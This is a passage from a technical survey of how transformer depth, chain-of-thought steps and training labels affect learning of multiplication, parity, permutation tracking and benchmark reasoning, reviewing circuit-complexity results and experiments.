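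The same thing happened when Dziri and colleagues included every step of long multiplication in the training text. The written steps did not help with larger products, although they should have if the only problem was that a single forward pass is too shallow, because each step requires little depth. Training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not help either.

The models had partly learned shortcuts for individual digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 347 × 268 ends in 6, just as 7 × 8 = 56 does. The first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the factors. A model can learn these patterns without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues found them in answers that were otherwise wrong.

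Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that much of the difficulty of integer multiplication comes from writing numbers as a row of digits, where digits that have to interact can be far apart. Wei instead uses a grid in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the product of bit *i* of one number and bit *j* of the other. A small network then repeatedly updates every cell, using only that cell and its immediate neighbours. Bits with the same place value move diagonally to the same cell in the first column, and carries move along that column one place at a time.

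For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the first column receives 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 in the places for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The 2 in the 4s place becomes 0 and carries 1 to the 8s place, which then also holds 2. The same carry repeats through the 8s and 16s places, giving 100011, or 35. A network with 321 weights, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, correctly multiplied every pair Wei tested, up to 4,096 bits.

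This success depends on more than the layout. The grid already contains all the products of single bits, so only the addition remains. Training provides the correct next state for each update. The number of updates also grows with the length of the numbers, from 18 for 16 bits to 4,106 for 4,096 bits, so the computation's depth is not fixed.

The layout is also not enough by itself. Wei trained five networks on the same grid: three small transformers, a Mamba network and a network that takes one cell at a time as input. All five failed on numbers longer than those in training. Wei reports that they had all learned single updates perfectly and made errors only when repeating them. This is implausible for the one-cell network, because a cell's next value depends on its neighbours.

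No experiment in the paper changes only the layout, so the claim about its importance is untested. Earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, which Wei cites, gives the claim some support. They raised a transformer's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0 to 99.9 percent by combining changes of a kind that includes reversing the order of the output digits and training on short numbers first. But that result is for a single length, and adding layers is another change of this kind.

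### Telling a depth failure from a failure to learn

The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Yuan and colleagues, for example, list multi-digit addition among the tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot do, but constant depth is enough for it. A carry reaches a given place exactly when some lower place produces one and every place in between passes it on. A circuit can check all the lower places in parallel, so the depth it needs does not grow with the length of the numbers.

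If one network of a given depth learns to solve instances of a given size, that depth is enough for instances of that size. A network's failure doesn't prove that it has too few layers, because a different training method might succeed at the same depth. The 12-layer network that failed on four hops after one million training questions succeeded after two million, so it had failed because it had too little data.

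The experiments on A5 suggest three ways to gather evidence for or against a depth limit as an explanation. Researchers can provide labels for intermediate results, train the same network on a constant-depth task of similar size, and compare adding layers with adding width while keeping the number of weights equal.

Training a model on written steps is another way to test whether too little depth causes its failures on larger instances. If the model still fails, as GPT-3 did with multiplication, too little depth is unlikely to be the main cause. If it succeeds, the earlier failures could have come from too little serial depth or from training labels with too little detail, because written steps add both.

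## Parity, which one pass can compute but training rarely finds

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, as 1101 does, and 0 otherwise. Transformers have trouble learning parity even though constant depth is enough to compute it, so it helps separate the two benefits of written steps, which are extra serial depth and more detailed labels.

### How one pass can compute parity

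Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of the same length. On *n* bits, the average sensitivity is *n* for parity, about 0.8√*n* for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. For 100 bits, that is 100 for parity and about 8 for majority.

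One way to prove that parity is not in AC0 is to fix a random selection of the input bits. The output of an AC0 circuit then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, while parity still depends on all of them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues recount that Hahn applied this method in 2020 to transformers with unique hard attention, before Hao and colleagues proved that such transformers can compute only functions in AC0.

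A softmax attention head can return the fraction of 1s in a string, which is 3/4 for 1101. To compute parity on four bits, the feed-forward network has to output 1 for 1/4 and 3/4, and 0 for 0, 1/2 and 1. On *n* bits, neighbouring fractions are only 1/*n* apart and the right answer alternates *n* times, so a single feed-forward network needs more units as *n* grows. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer with softmax attention that computes parity at every length. Their construction encodes position *i* as *i*/*n*, so the length of the whole string must be available at every position, which is not the case for a language model reading from left to right.

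Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that two layers are the minimum for computing parity if the vector length and the number of heads are fixed. In a one-layer transformer, only attention at the last position affects the answer. Each number a head computes there is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits, and the rest of the network applies a fixed set of polynomial conditions to these ratios. Such functions have an average sensitivity of at most about √*n* times a power of log *n*, whereas parity's is *n*.

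Their own four-layer construction works without being given the length of the string, even when each position reads only earlier ones. A model with dozens of layers therefore has enough depth for parity, so the difficulty must be in finding the right weights.

### Why the right weights are hard to find

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to layer normalization. In this operation, a transformer subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation.

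Without layer normalization, flipping one of *n* bits changes the output at any other position by an amount of order 1/*n*, because attention averages over all positions. For parity, this small change has to reverse the answer. Layer normalization can enlarge the change because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which is close to zero when the entries are nearly equal. For example, the entries 0.001 and −0.001 become 1 and −1.

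Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest enlargement in each layer to get what they call the blowup. They prove that

*C* × *B* ≥ *s*/√(*n* log *n*) − *H*/*n*,

where *B* is the average of the squared blowup, *s* the average sensitivity and *H* the number of heads, and *C* increases with the size of the weights. For majority, the right-hand side does not grow with *n*. For parity, the first term is √(*n*/log *n*), which is about seven times as large at 10,000 bits as at 100. Computing parity on longer strings therefore takes larger weights or more enlargement.

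A network that relies on this enlargement needs the entries to stay nearly equal, but a small random change to the weights usually moves them apart. This raises the standard deviation and reduces the enlargement, so the network becomes less sensitive to its input and no longer computes parity.

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a network outputs exactly 1 or −1, even a tiny random change to its weights alters its output on long strings by an expected squared amount of at least about *s*/*n*. This bound approaches zero for majority but is 1 for parity, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. The theorem applies when the network's vectors have more than 12 times as many dimensions as it has layers, which is true of typical language models.

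Weights that compute parity on long strings therefore lie in a very steep minimum of the training error. They take up little of the space of possible weights, so a random starting point is unlikely to be near them, and gradient-based training tends to end in flatter minima. The steepness also affects easy-to-hard transfer, because weights that are very slightly off can give the right answer on every short string and the wrong one on long strings, even though the network has enough layers for both.

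The theorem describes the minimum, not the path training takes, so it does not prove that training fails. It also concerns strings whose length grows without limit, and networks in which, unlike in most language models, every position reads every other.

Hahn and Rofin trained separate networks for each string length from 4 to 30 and kept the runs that succeeded. They then added small random numbers to the weights and measured how much the output changed. For parity, the change grew steadily with length. For majority and two other functions with low sensitivity, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Training can find parity at short fixed lengths. In successful runs on 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly, just as the minimum became much steeper.

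They also tested whether transformers prefer less sensitive functions in general. They trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labeled by a random function. The transformers' answers on the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the original. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when they learned this less sensitive function than when they learned the original.

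### Finding a hidden subset of bits

Many papers on learning parity study a different problem, in which the answer is the parity of *k* of the *n* input bits and the learner has to work out from examples which *k* bits count. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets.

Sensitivity does not explain why this search is hard. If only three bits out of a thousand count, the average sensitivity is 3. Full parity has high sensitivity but no subset to find, because every bit counts. Both obstacles are present only when *k* is large and the subset is secret.

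The search is hard because different parities are uncorrelated. For instance, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1 and 3 exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is true of half of all strings. A learner that has 31 of the 32 secret bits right and one wrong still does no better than chance, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close.

Gradient descent has the same problem. The gradient of the average squared error depends on the secret subset only through the correlation between the right answers and the model's response to a change in each weight. These responses cannot correlate strongly with many parities at once, because the squared correlations with all parities add up to at most a fixed total. The typical squared correlation is therefore at most this total divided by the number of possible subsets. With 32 secret bits out of 64, the typical correlation is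 about a billionth of the size of the model's responses, so a very small error in the gradient can hide it. Full parity has only one possible subset, so this argument gives no reason to expect difficulty there.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses this to prove a limit on training from answers alone. The proof assumes that *k* is proportional to *n* and that an adversary adds an exponentially small error to each gradient. If the dataset is exponentially large, the squared error after a polynomial number of gradient steps is still almost as high as if the model always answered 0. If the dataset is only polynomial in size, random parities are slightly correlated by chance, so the proof rules out success only within a certain polynomial number of steps.

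Other methods can find the subset quickly. Each example gives an equation about which bits count. If the string 1101 has the answer 1, the subset must contain either one or all three of bits 1, 2 and 4. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about *n* examples and *n*³ operations. Kim and Suzuki acknowledge that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can also in principle solve the problem in polynomial time. Their limit applies to methods that learn only from a gradient averaged over the whole dataset.

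Elimination stops working if some of the answers in the data are wrong, because it combines equations and the errors accumulate. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known method for noisy data takes time exponential in about *n*/log *n*.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument, based on memory. A network with fewer than about *nk* weights cannot store enough examples to work out the subset. The paper proves that if such a network goes through the data only a constant number of times, the number of examples it needs to do better than chance is exponential in *k*. The obstacle is learning the function, since a one-layer network of this size can express it. This is compatible with the proof that one layer is not enough for full parity, because this network gets wider as *k* grows.

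Their restriction to a constant number of passes through the data matters. Wen and colleagues trained transformers without written steps on 20-bit strings with 6 secret bits, using 10,000 examples, about 1 percent of all possible strings. After up to 1,000 passes through these examples, nearly all the networks answered new strings perfectly. A four-layer network also succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million, which suggests that repetition helped it more than variety.

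### Writing the running parity

To compute the parity of all the bits, a model can write the parity of those it has read so far and update it one bit at a time. On 1101, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Step | Parity so far | Next bit | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each written bit depends only on the previous written bit and the next input bit. Flipping the first input bit flips every bit the model should write, giving 0, 1, 1, 0, but each later step has to account only for the change in the bit written just before it. Each step therefore has a sensitivity of 2, regardless of the string's length.

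Hahn and Rofin prove that each step's sensitivity likewise stays bounded for any machine with a fixed number of states. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, the minimum stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits. A flat minimum at one length does not guarantee that parity chains will carry over to longer strings.

When the subset is hidden, written steps also show the learner which bits count. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 1, 3 and 4. For the input 1101, the running parities are 1, 1, 0. Over many examples, the first written bit always equals bit 1, the second differs from the first exactly when bit 3 is 1, and the third differs from the second exactly when bit 4 is 1. The learner can therefore find the hidden bits one at a time. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, it has to consider at most 64 candidates at each of 32 steps, or 2,048 in total, instead of 1.8 × 10^18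 subsets.

Even revealing part of the calculation helps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task in which each answer is the parity of three bits. Revealing one of those bits leaves a parity of two bits, which a model can learn from a number of examples nearly proportional to the input length.

Kim and Suzuki arrange the steps as a tree instead of a list. The model computes the parities of pairs of secret bits, then combines the results in pairs until one bit is left. Training includes the correct value at every node, and the model receives the correct earlier values when it predicts a later one (teacher forcing). They prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient update, from slightly more than *n*² examples.

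The update works because attention initially gives every earlier position the same weight. The gradient for a node then contains one term for each pair of earlier positions, and each term measures how well that pair's parity predicts the node's value. The parity of the two positions that determine the node's value predicts it perfectly, while nearly all other pairs predict it at close to chance. The update therefore increases the attention weights on those two positions.

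Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 secret bits. The model trained only on final answers did no better than always answering 0. It had enough depth, because they applied its layer 31 times in a row for the 32-bit case, once for each node of the tree. Using a network with several layers did not help. The model trained with teacher forcing learned the task. Without teacher forcing, labels for every node were not enough, because errors at early nodes spoiled the inputs to later ones. Training succeeded again when the model ignored later nodes until the earlier ones had become informative.

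Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained on running parities needs a number of examples nearly linear in *n*, while without these steps it needs a number exponential in *k*. In experiments without steps on 30-bit strings, the number of examples needed grew exponentially as the number of secret bits rose from one to four. On 100-bit strings, training without steps reached its limit of 10 million examples once four bits were secret. With steps, a network with one layer and one attention head learned every case from 20 secret bits to all 100, and the number of examples grew roughly linearly.

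After training, each written position attended mainly to the one secret bit it needed. Wen and colleagues also found that attention in Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, was concentrated on fewer tokens when school mathematics problems came with worked solutions. This fits the idea that steps in ordinary solutions also depend on few earlier tokens, but it does not show that models learn better from worked solutions for that reason.

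For full parity, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive limits on the error a network makes on new strings after fitting its training data. They construct a transformer that averages the relevant bits and reads the parity off the average, and calculate how steep its minimum is. The steepness grows at most with the cube of the number of bits the answer depends on. For a 20-bit string, an answer computed in one pass depends on all 20 bits, but each written step depends on only 2, so the cube falls from 8,000 to 8.

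Lintilhac and Shaikh then assume that training finds weights no larger than those of their construction, in a minimum no steeper than its own. In their tests on functions that combine parities of up to five bits, this held by a factor of about a hundred. Under this assumption, their bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers in one pass, and linearly when it writes out steps. Both are upper bounds, so they guarantee that learning with written steps works given enough examples, but they do not prove that learning in one pass fails.

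### Removing the steps after training

If a model needs written steps only to learn parity, it should be able to do without them afterwards. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning through Internalization* that this is possible for the parity of a hidden subset of bits. They first train a simplified one-layer transformer to write the running parities of the hidden bits. They then remove these written parities one at a time, starting with the first, and continue training after each removal. The final model gives the right answer for every string in a single pass.

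Each stage adds one secret bit to what the model computes directly. If the model already adds up secret bits 1 to 5 and outputs their parity, it only has to find the sixth secret bit when the next written bit becomes its target. After the last stage, it adds up all the secret bits and applies a function that returns 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. Tsilivis and colleagues build this function into the network, so the model does not have to learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a related method, in which padding gradually replaces the nodes of a parity tree and the model has to compute them in its layers.

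The same approach worked in an ordinary feed-forward network for a parity of 12 secret bits out of 25, even though 10 percent of the final answers were wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues gave the network the running parities as extra inputs, then set these inputs to zero one by one, and the network learned to answer without them. Training on the answers alone failed.

They also trained standard transformers to track a dial's position through 15 to 25 turns. Tracking a dial with two positions is the same as computing full parity. Four-layer networks failed when trained only on the final position, but often succeeded in one pass after training with written steps that were then removed. In tests on a seven-position dial, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones with about the same number of weights, and networks with 25 layers did poorly. The networks had therefore not just moved each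 written step into its own layer.

Networks that no longer wrote the steps often failed when the turns came from a different distribution than in training, whereas networks that still wrote them remained accurate. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the networks without steps had not learned a robust way to add many turns at once.

Written steps can thus be necessary for learning a task even when the network has enough depth to solve it without them.

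## Chain of thought as added depth

Besides making some tasks easier to learn, written steps supply extra serial depth for tasks such as following five cups.

### From the last layer back to the first

When a 60-layer model writes a token, a result from layer 60 becomes an input to layer 1 of the next pass. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A model that writes *T* tokens before its answer makes *T* + 1 passes, so its longest chain of dependent layers is (*T* + 1) × 60. With 100 tokens, that is 6,060 layers instead of 60.

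However, a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries only about 17 bits, and anything that has to return to layer 1 must fit into the written tokens. The order of five cups fits easily because it takes only 7 bits.

The table shows a chain for the eight swaps that the pairwise method combined in three rounds. The cups start as A B C D E.

| Step | Positions swapped | Row the model writes |
|---|---|---|
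| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | B C D E A |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | A C D E B |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | A E D C B |
| 7 | 1 and 2 | E A D C B |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | E A B C D |

The chain needs eight dependent steps, while the pairwise method needs three. But the chain does not need more layers as the number of swaps grows.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, if it writes about *T* tokens. The model writes the value of one gate at a time, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. Each position encoding gives the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward network applies AND, OR or NOT to them.

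Suppose the inputs are *x*1 = 0 and *x*2 = 1, gate 3 is NOT *x*1, and gate 4 is *x*2 AND gate 3. At position 2, the encoding describes gate 3, so the model fetches the 0 from position 1 and writes 1. At position 3, the encoding describes gate 4, so the model fetches the 1s from positions 2 and 3 and writes 1. The number of tokens depends only on the circuit's size, so a circuit with 500 gates in a single line takes as many tokens as one with 500 gates side by side.

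For the cups, a circuit can represent the current row with 7 bits. Computing the next row from the current row and the next swap takes a fixed number of gates, *c*, so the circuit for *n* swaps has *cn* gates and the chain has about *cn* tokens. A model that has a separate token for each of the 120 rows can shorten the chain to *n* tokens.

The construction works even if every number in the model has a fixed number of bits. One pass of such a model can compute only functions in AC0, and following the cups is provably not one of them, so the proof that written steps help doesn't rely on any conjecture. For numbers with about log *n* bits, the proof relies on the conjecture that TC0 is different from NC1.

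The position encodings contain the circuit, so the model needs different encodings for each input length. The theorem therefore shows that suitable weights exist at each length, but not that one set of weights works at all lengths.

Li and colleagues also tested whether chains help only because they provide more labels. They trained one set of transformers to write the running results as a chain, and another to predict the same results at the input positions without writing anything. On rearrangements of five objects, only the transformers with a chain did well. Without one, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. On iterated squaring with numbers below 1,000, one layer was enough for transformers with a chain. Both sets had the intermediate results as labels, so labels alone do not explain the difference.

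### What each chain length adds

A model with one set of weights for all lengths needs another way to find the right input at each step. To write the fifth row of cups, for example, it has to read the fifth swap. Attention can count positions, but it returns each count as a fraction whose denominator varies by position. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) solve this problem with layer normalization, which scales the vector (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*) to length 1. The result depends only on the ratio of *x* to *y*, so 5/12 and 1/12 give the same vector as 5/30 and 1/30, and both pairs represent the number 5. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so an attention head can use it to pick out the fifth swap.

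A transformer can simulate any finite-state machine by writing out the machine's state after each input token, then one more token for the answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the method to Turing machines, a standard model of sequential computers in which a machine reads and writes symbols on tapes. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions in which it moved along its tapes. To recover the symbol at the machine's current position on a tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what it wrote then.

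An ordinary computer can also simulate the transformer. The simulation runs *n* + *T* passes, each comparing the newest position with at most *n* + *T* positions, so it takes about (*n* + *T*)² operations, apart from factors that grow with log *n*. If *T* is polynomial in *n*, so is the running time, and a transformer with a chain of polynomial length therefore cannot solve problems outside P.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute |
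|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every regular language, including the five cups, and everything a Turing machine can do in *n* steps |
| About *n*² | Also graph connectivity, by an ordinary step-by-step search |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues prove the result for log *n* tokens, using fixed-point numbers, by showing that a circuit can check all the possible short texts in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list TC0 as the limit in their survey. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser bound, which places these transformers in the logarithmic-memory class L, and say they know of no concrete problem for which log *n* steps would help.

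Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume that attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and that each layer can normalize a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. They also point out that the constructions do not show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well.

### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies circuit complexity to more familiar tasks, including arithmetic expressions, linear equations and dynamic programming. Merrill and Sabharwal credit the paper with showing that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve otherwise.

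A model can evaluate an arithmetic expression one operation per line, as in 2 × (3 + 4) − 5, then 2 × 7 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9. Each new line requires one small calculation and copying the rest of the expression. Because of the copying, the chain's length grows roughly with the square of the expression's length.

Dynamic programming solves a problem by filling in a table whose entries depend on earlier ones. It can compute edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. For two 100-letter words, the table has about 10,000 entries, and each depends on two letters and three neighbouring entries. A model can write the table row by row, using a few tokens per entry.

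But entries on the same diagonal do not depend on each other, so a parallel machine could fill in the table in about 200 rounds. In a chain of thought, the model writes all the entries one after another, including those that could be computed at the same time. The chain can therefore be much longer than the serial depth of the task.

### How many steps are necessary

The constructions give chain lengths that are sufficient, but shorter chains might also work. He and colleagues prove that a shallow circuit cannot write a useful chain from the question alone. Suppose such a circuit imitates the model's chains, and let *η* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to any set of chains. Replacing the model's chains with the imitations lowers its accuracy by at most *η*. But the imitation and the final answering pass form a pipeline with a fixed number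 of stages, so the pipeline's accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling. Therefore, *η* must be at least the model's accuracy minus that ceiling.

If He and colleagues' conjecture about TC0 is true, this means that *η* is at least about 59/60 for a model that is always right on random sequences in A5. A long chain that only restates the question or fills in a template cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling. The number of written steps that depend on one another has to grow with the input, but the theorem does not give a rate.

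In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study transformers in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. They prove that, to compute the parity of *n* bits, such a transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least linearly with *n*.

The proof fixes some of the input bits to divert the attention heads from the rest. Each vector in the network then depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* does not grow with the input length *n*. With *H* heads and *L* layers, fixing *cHL* more bits for each written token determines the whole chain and the answer. If *cHL* were 50, a chain of 1,000 tokens would require fixing 50,000 more bits. On an input of a million bits, most bits would still be free, but none of them could change the answer. Such a chain could not compute parity,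 because flipping any one bit changes the parity.

The argument is less obvious than it may seem, because the position a head reads can depend on the entire input, even though each head reads only one. For example, a single head can check whether all *n* bits are 1 by looking for a 0, without a chain of thought.

For regular languages, Amiri and colleagues find that these transformers need no chain if the language is in AC0, and otherwise need one that grows at least in proportion to *n*. The five-cups problem is outside AC0, so a chain of length √*n* would not be enough. The bound holds even if the vocabulary and the vectors grow with *n*. Amiri and colleagues also prove that multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability need chains of at least linear length, and they give chains that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

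These results depend heavily on the assumption about attention. A four-layer transformer with softmax attention can compute parity in one pass, so it needs no written steps. Amiri and colleagues defend the assumption by citing studies in which many attention heads in real language models concentrate on a few positions. They also point out that transformers rarely learn long parities without a chain of thought. Their bound may therefore be a better guide to the chains that models learn to write than to the shortest possible chains.

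In tests, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains of at least linear length. This doesn't show whether they could manage with shorter chains.

### Chains that skip steps

He and colleagues tested shorter chains by training four-layer networks to write only every *k*-th running product in A5. For 16 elements and *k* = 2, the chain contains the products of the first 2, 4, 6, …, 16 elements, so *T* = 8 tokens. They trained three networks for each chain length, on sequences of 16, 32, 64 and 128 elements. The networks were always right with *T* = *n*, but with any shorter chain, including *T* = *n*/2, their accuracy stayed at chance, 1/60.

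He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. A chain of *n*/2 tokens also grows with the input, but it did not help, and the networks did worse than the theory requires.

The networks with a chain almost certainly had enough layers to skip steps. Networks of the same size without a chain tracked about 30 products in one pass when they had a label at every position. With *k* = 2, each step only has to combine the previous product with two new elements.

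In theory, a chain can skip more steps as the input gets longer. A circuit can look up the product of log2 *n* elements of A5 in a table with 60^(log2 *n*) rows, or about *n*^5.9, which is polynomial in *n*. For 1,024 elements, the chain would combine ten at a time and write 103 tokens instead of 1,024. The table would have about 6 × 10^17 rows, too many for any real network. A network can instead combine the ten elements in pairs.

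He et al. conjecture that a transformer with log *n* bits per number needs a chain of length at least proportional to *n*/log *n* to track a product of *n* elements of A5. This cannot be true if the width of the transformer's vectors may grow polynomially with *n*. Li et al. prove that each token can then compute a whole TC0 circuit instead of a single gate. Such a circuit can look up the products of log *n* blocks of log *n* elements each, then the product of the results. A few tokens are therefore enough for (log *n*)² elements, and a chain of length proportional to *n*/(log *n*)² is enough for all *n*. The conjecture may still hold for narrower transformers.

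The failure at *k* = 2 more likely comes from training. When a chain includes every product, each step combines two elements, which gives 60² = 3,600 cases to learn. With *k* = 2, most steps combine three elements, which gives 60³ = 216,000. A network that has learned to use only two of the three still does no better than chance, because every answer remains equally likely. Finding a hidden subset of bits is hard for a similar reason.

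A lack of examples is a less likely explanation. The networks for 16 elements trained on about 1.5 million sequences with eight written products each, or more than 50 examples for each of the 216,000 cases. Researchers could test whether the missing labels are the cause by keeping labels for the skipped products at the input positions while the network writes only every second product.

Skipping steps worked better for parity. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and found that they succeeded when the chain included only every second or third running parity, but not when it was much shorter. A step that adds three bits to the previous parity has only 16 cases, which may explain why it is easier to learn than a step in A5. But the number of cases cannot fully explain the results, because a step that adds four bits still has only 32 cases.

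Large pretrained models use far more tokens than the task requires. He and colleagues described the A5 problem to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object and gave the effect of each rotation in the prompt. For sequences of 4 to 16 rotations, a chain helped only with at least 512 tokens. With up to 2,048 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly solved 62 percent of sequences of four rotations, 29 percent of those with eight and 4 percent of those with sixteen. On a dial with 60 positions, which requires no extra depth, its accuracy fell from 60 to 14 to 1 percent. These failures therefore do not show that A5 needs more steps than the dial.

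### When writing steps does not help

If one pass has enough depth for a task and the model has learned to use that depth, written steps should bring little benefit. Kurtulush tested this with three language models on five common benchmarks. In one condition, the models answered directly within 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on competition mathematics and 256 on programming. In the other, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning, and the complexity class Kurtulush assigned to each benchmark. P-complete problems are the hardest in P.

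| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | P-complete | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | P-complete | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | TC0 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | TC0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval, Python functions | L | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

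Kurtulush had predicted that reasoning would not raise accuracy on MMLU and might lower it, but accuracy rose slightly. The large gains in mathematics do not seem to come from memorizing answers in the training data, because they were still 60 to 65 points on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers.

Assigning these tasks to complexity classes does not support the depth explanation. A complexity class describes how the difficulty of a problem scales as its instances grow without limit, while GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. Nobody has proved that school mathematics is P-complete or that exam questions are in TC0. Written steps may add little on an exam question just because the answer depends on whether the model can recall the relevant fact.

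Kurtulush also had a second language model label individual questions by the kind of computation they involve. Its agreement with the original labels was 0.293, against a target of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The second model assigned most HumanEval problems to the same kind as GSM8K, which would move them from L to P-complete. The disagreement therefore affects the depth class, which Kurtulush argues is all that matters.

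The reported correlation of 0.66 between depth and benefit is based on only two depth values, one for mathematics and programming and one for MMLU and ARC. It therefore adds little beyond the difference between these two groups of benchmarks.

Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy was 54 percent on problems with one calculation and 18 percent on problems with four to six. With written reasoning, its accuracy stayed above 91 percent on both. On MATH, direct accuracy fell from 46 to 15 percent as the number of equations in the solution rose from one to seven or more, while accuracy with reasoning fell only from 88 to 83 percent.

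In these results, written steps help more on problems with longer solutions, but serial depth may not be the reason, because some of the calculations may be independent of each other. A better test would compare problems with the same number of calculations but different numbers of dependent steps. Kurtulush acknowledges that writing more tokens also gives the model more computation, and that the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of writing down intermediate results.

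The HumanEval results by depth are unusable because they contradict the overall accuracy in the same paper. For direct answers by the 32B model, the results by depth imply that about 26 of 163 programs (16 percent) were correct, but the overall accuracy is 62 percent.

HumanEval is also the only benchmark on which written reasoning clearly lowered accuracy. The 7B model fell from 74 to 46 percent, and Kurtulush has no explanation. A depth limit is an unlikely cause, since writing a program of up to 256 tokens already takes many passes. The prompt format or the way the scoring extracted programs may have contributed, because the 7B model also outperformed the 32B model when both wrote code directly.

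## What labels on easy problems must contain

People can label an easy problem with its final answer or with a full written solution. They can also let the model write freely and reward it when its final answer is correct. The choice matters because a model needs to write steps to gain the serial depth that harder problems require.

Suppose a network has enough layers to follow five cups through 30 swaps in one pass, and no training sequence is longer than that. If each label is only the final order, the answer directly follows the question in the training text, so training makes the network more likely to answer at once. It can fit all its data without writing any intermediate orders. It may learn how swaps combine, but it does not learn to write down an intermediate order and continue from it, which it would need to do for 3,000 swaps.

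| Label on an easy problem | What training makes more likely | Reason to write steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Answering immediately | None |
| Written steps | Each step, then the answer | Yes, even if one pass would be enough |
| Reward after a free chain | Any text that ends in a correct answer | Only if steps make a correct answer more likely |

### When answers alone are too little

Labels that give only the answer can fail even on tasks that need no extra depth. He et al. trained small networks to tell whether a product of 16 to 64 rearrangements of five objects is even or odd, which only requires counting. With only this answer as a label, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, even after 120,000 training steps. When every position was labeled with the running product, 13 of 19 networks learned to tell even from odd at the same lengths.

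If standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, some functions cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone. Encryption with a secret key is an example. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, so seeing many inputs and outputs does not help a learner predict the next output. The intermediate results of the computation would help, because each depends on only a few earlier values.

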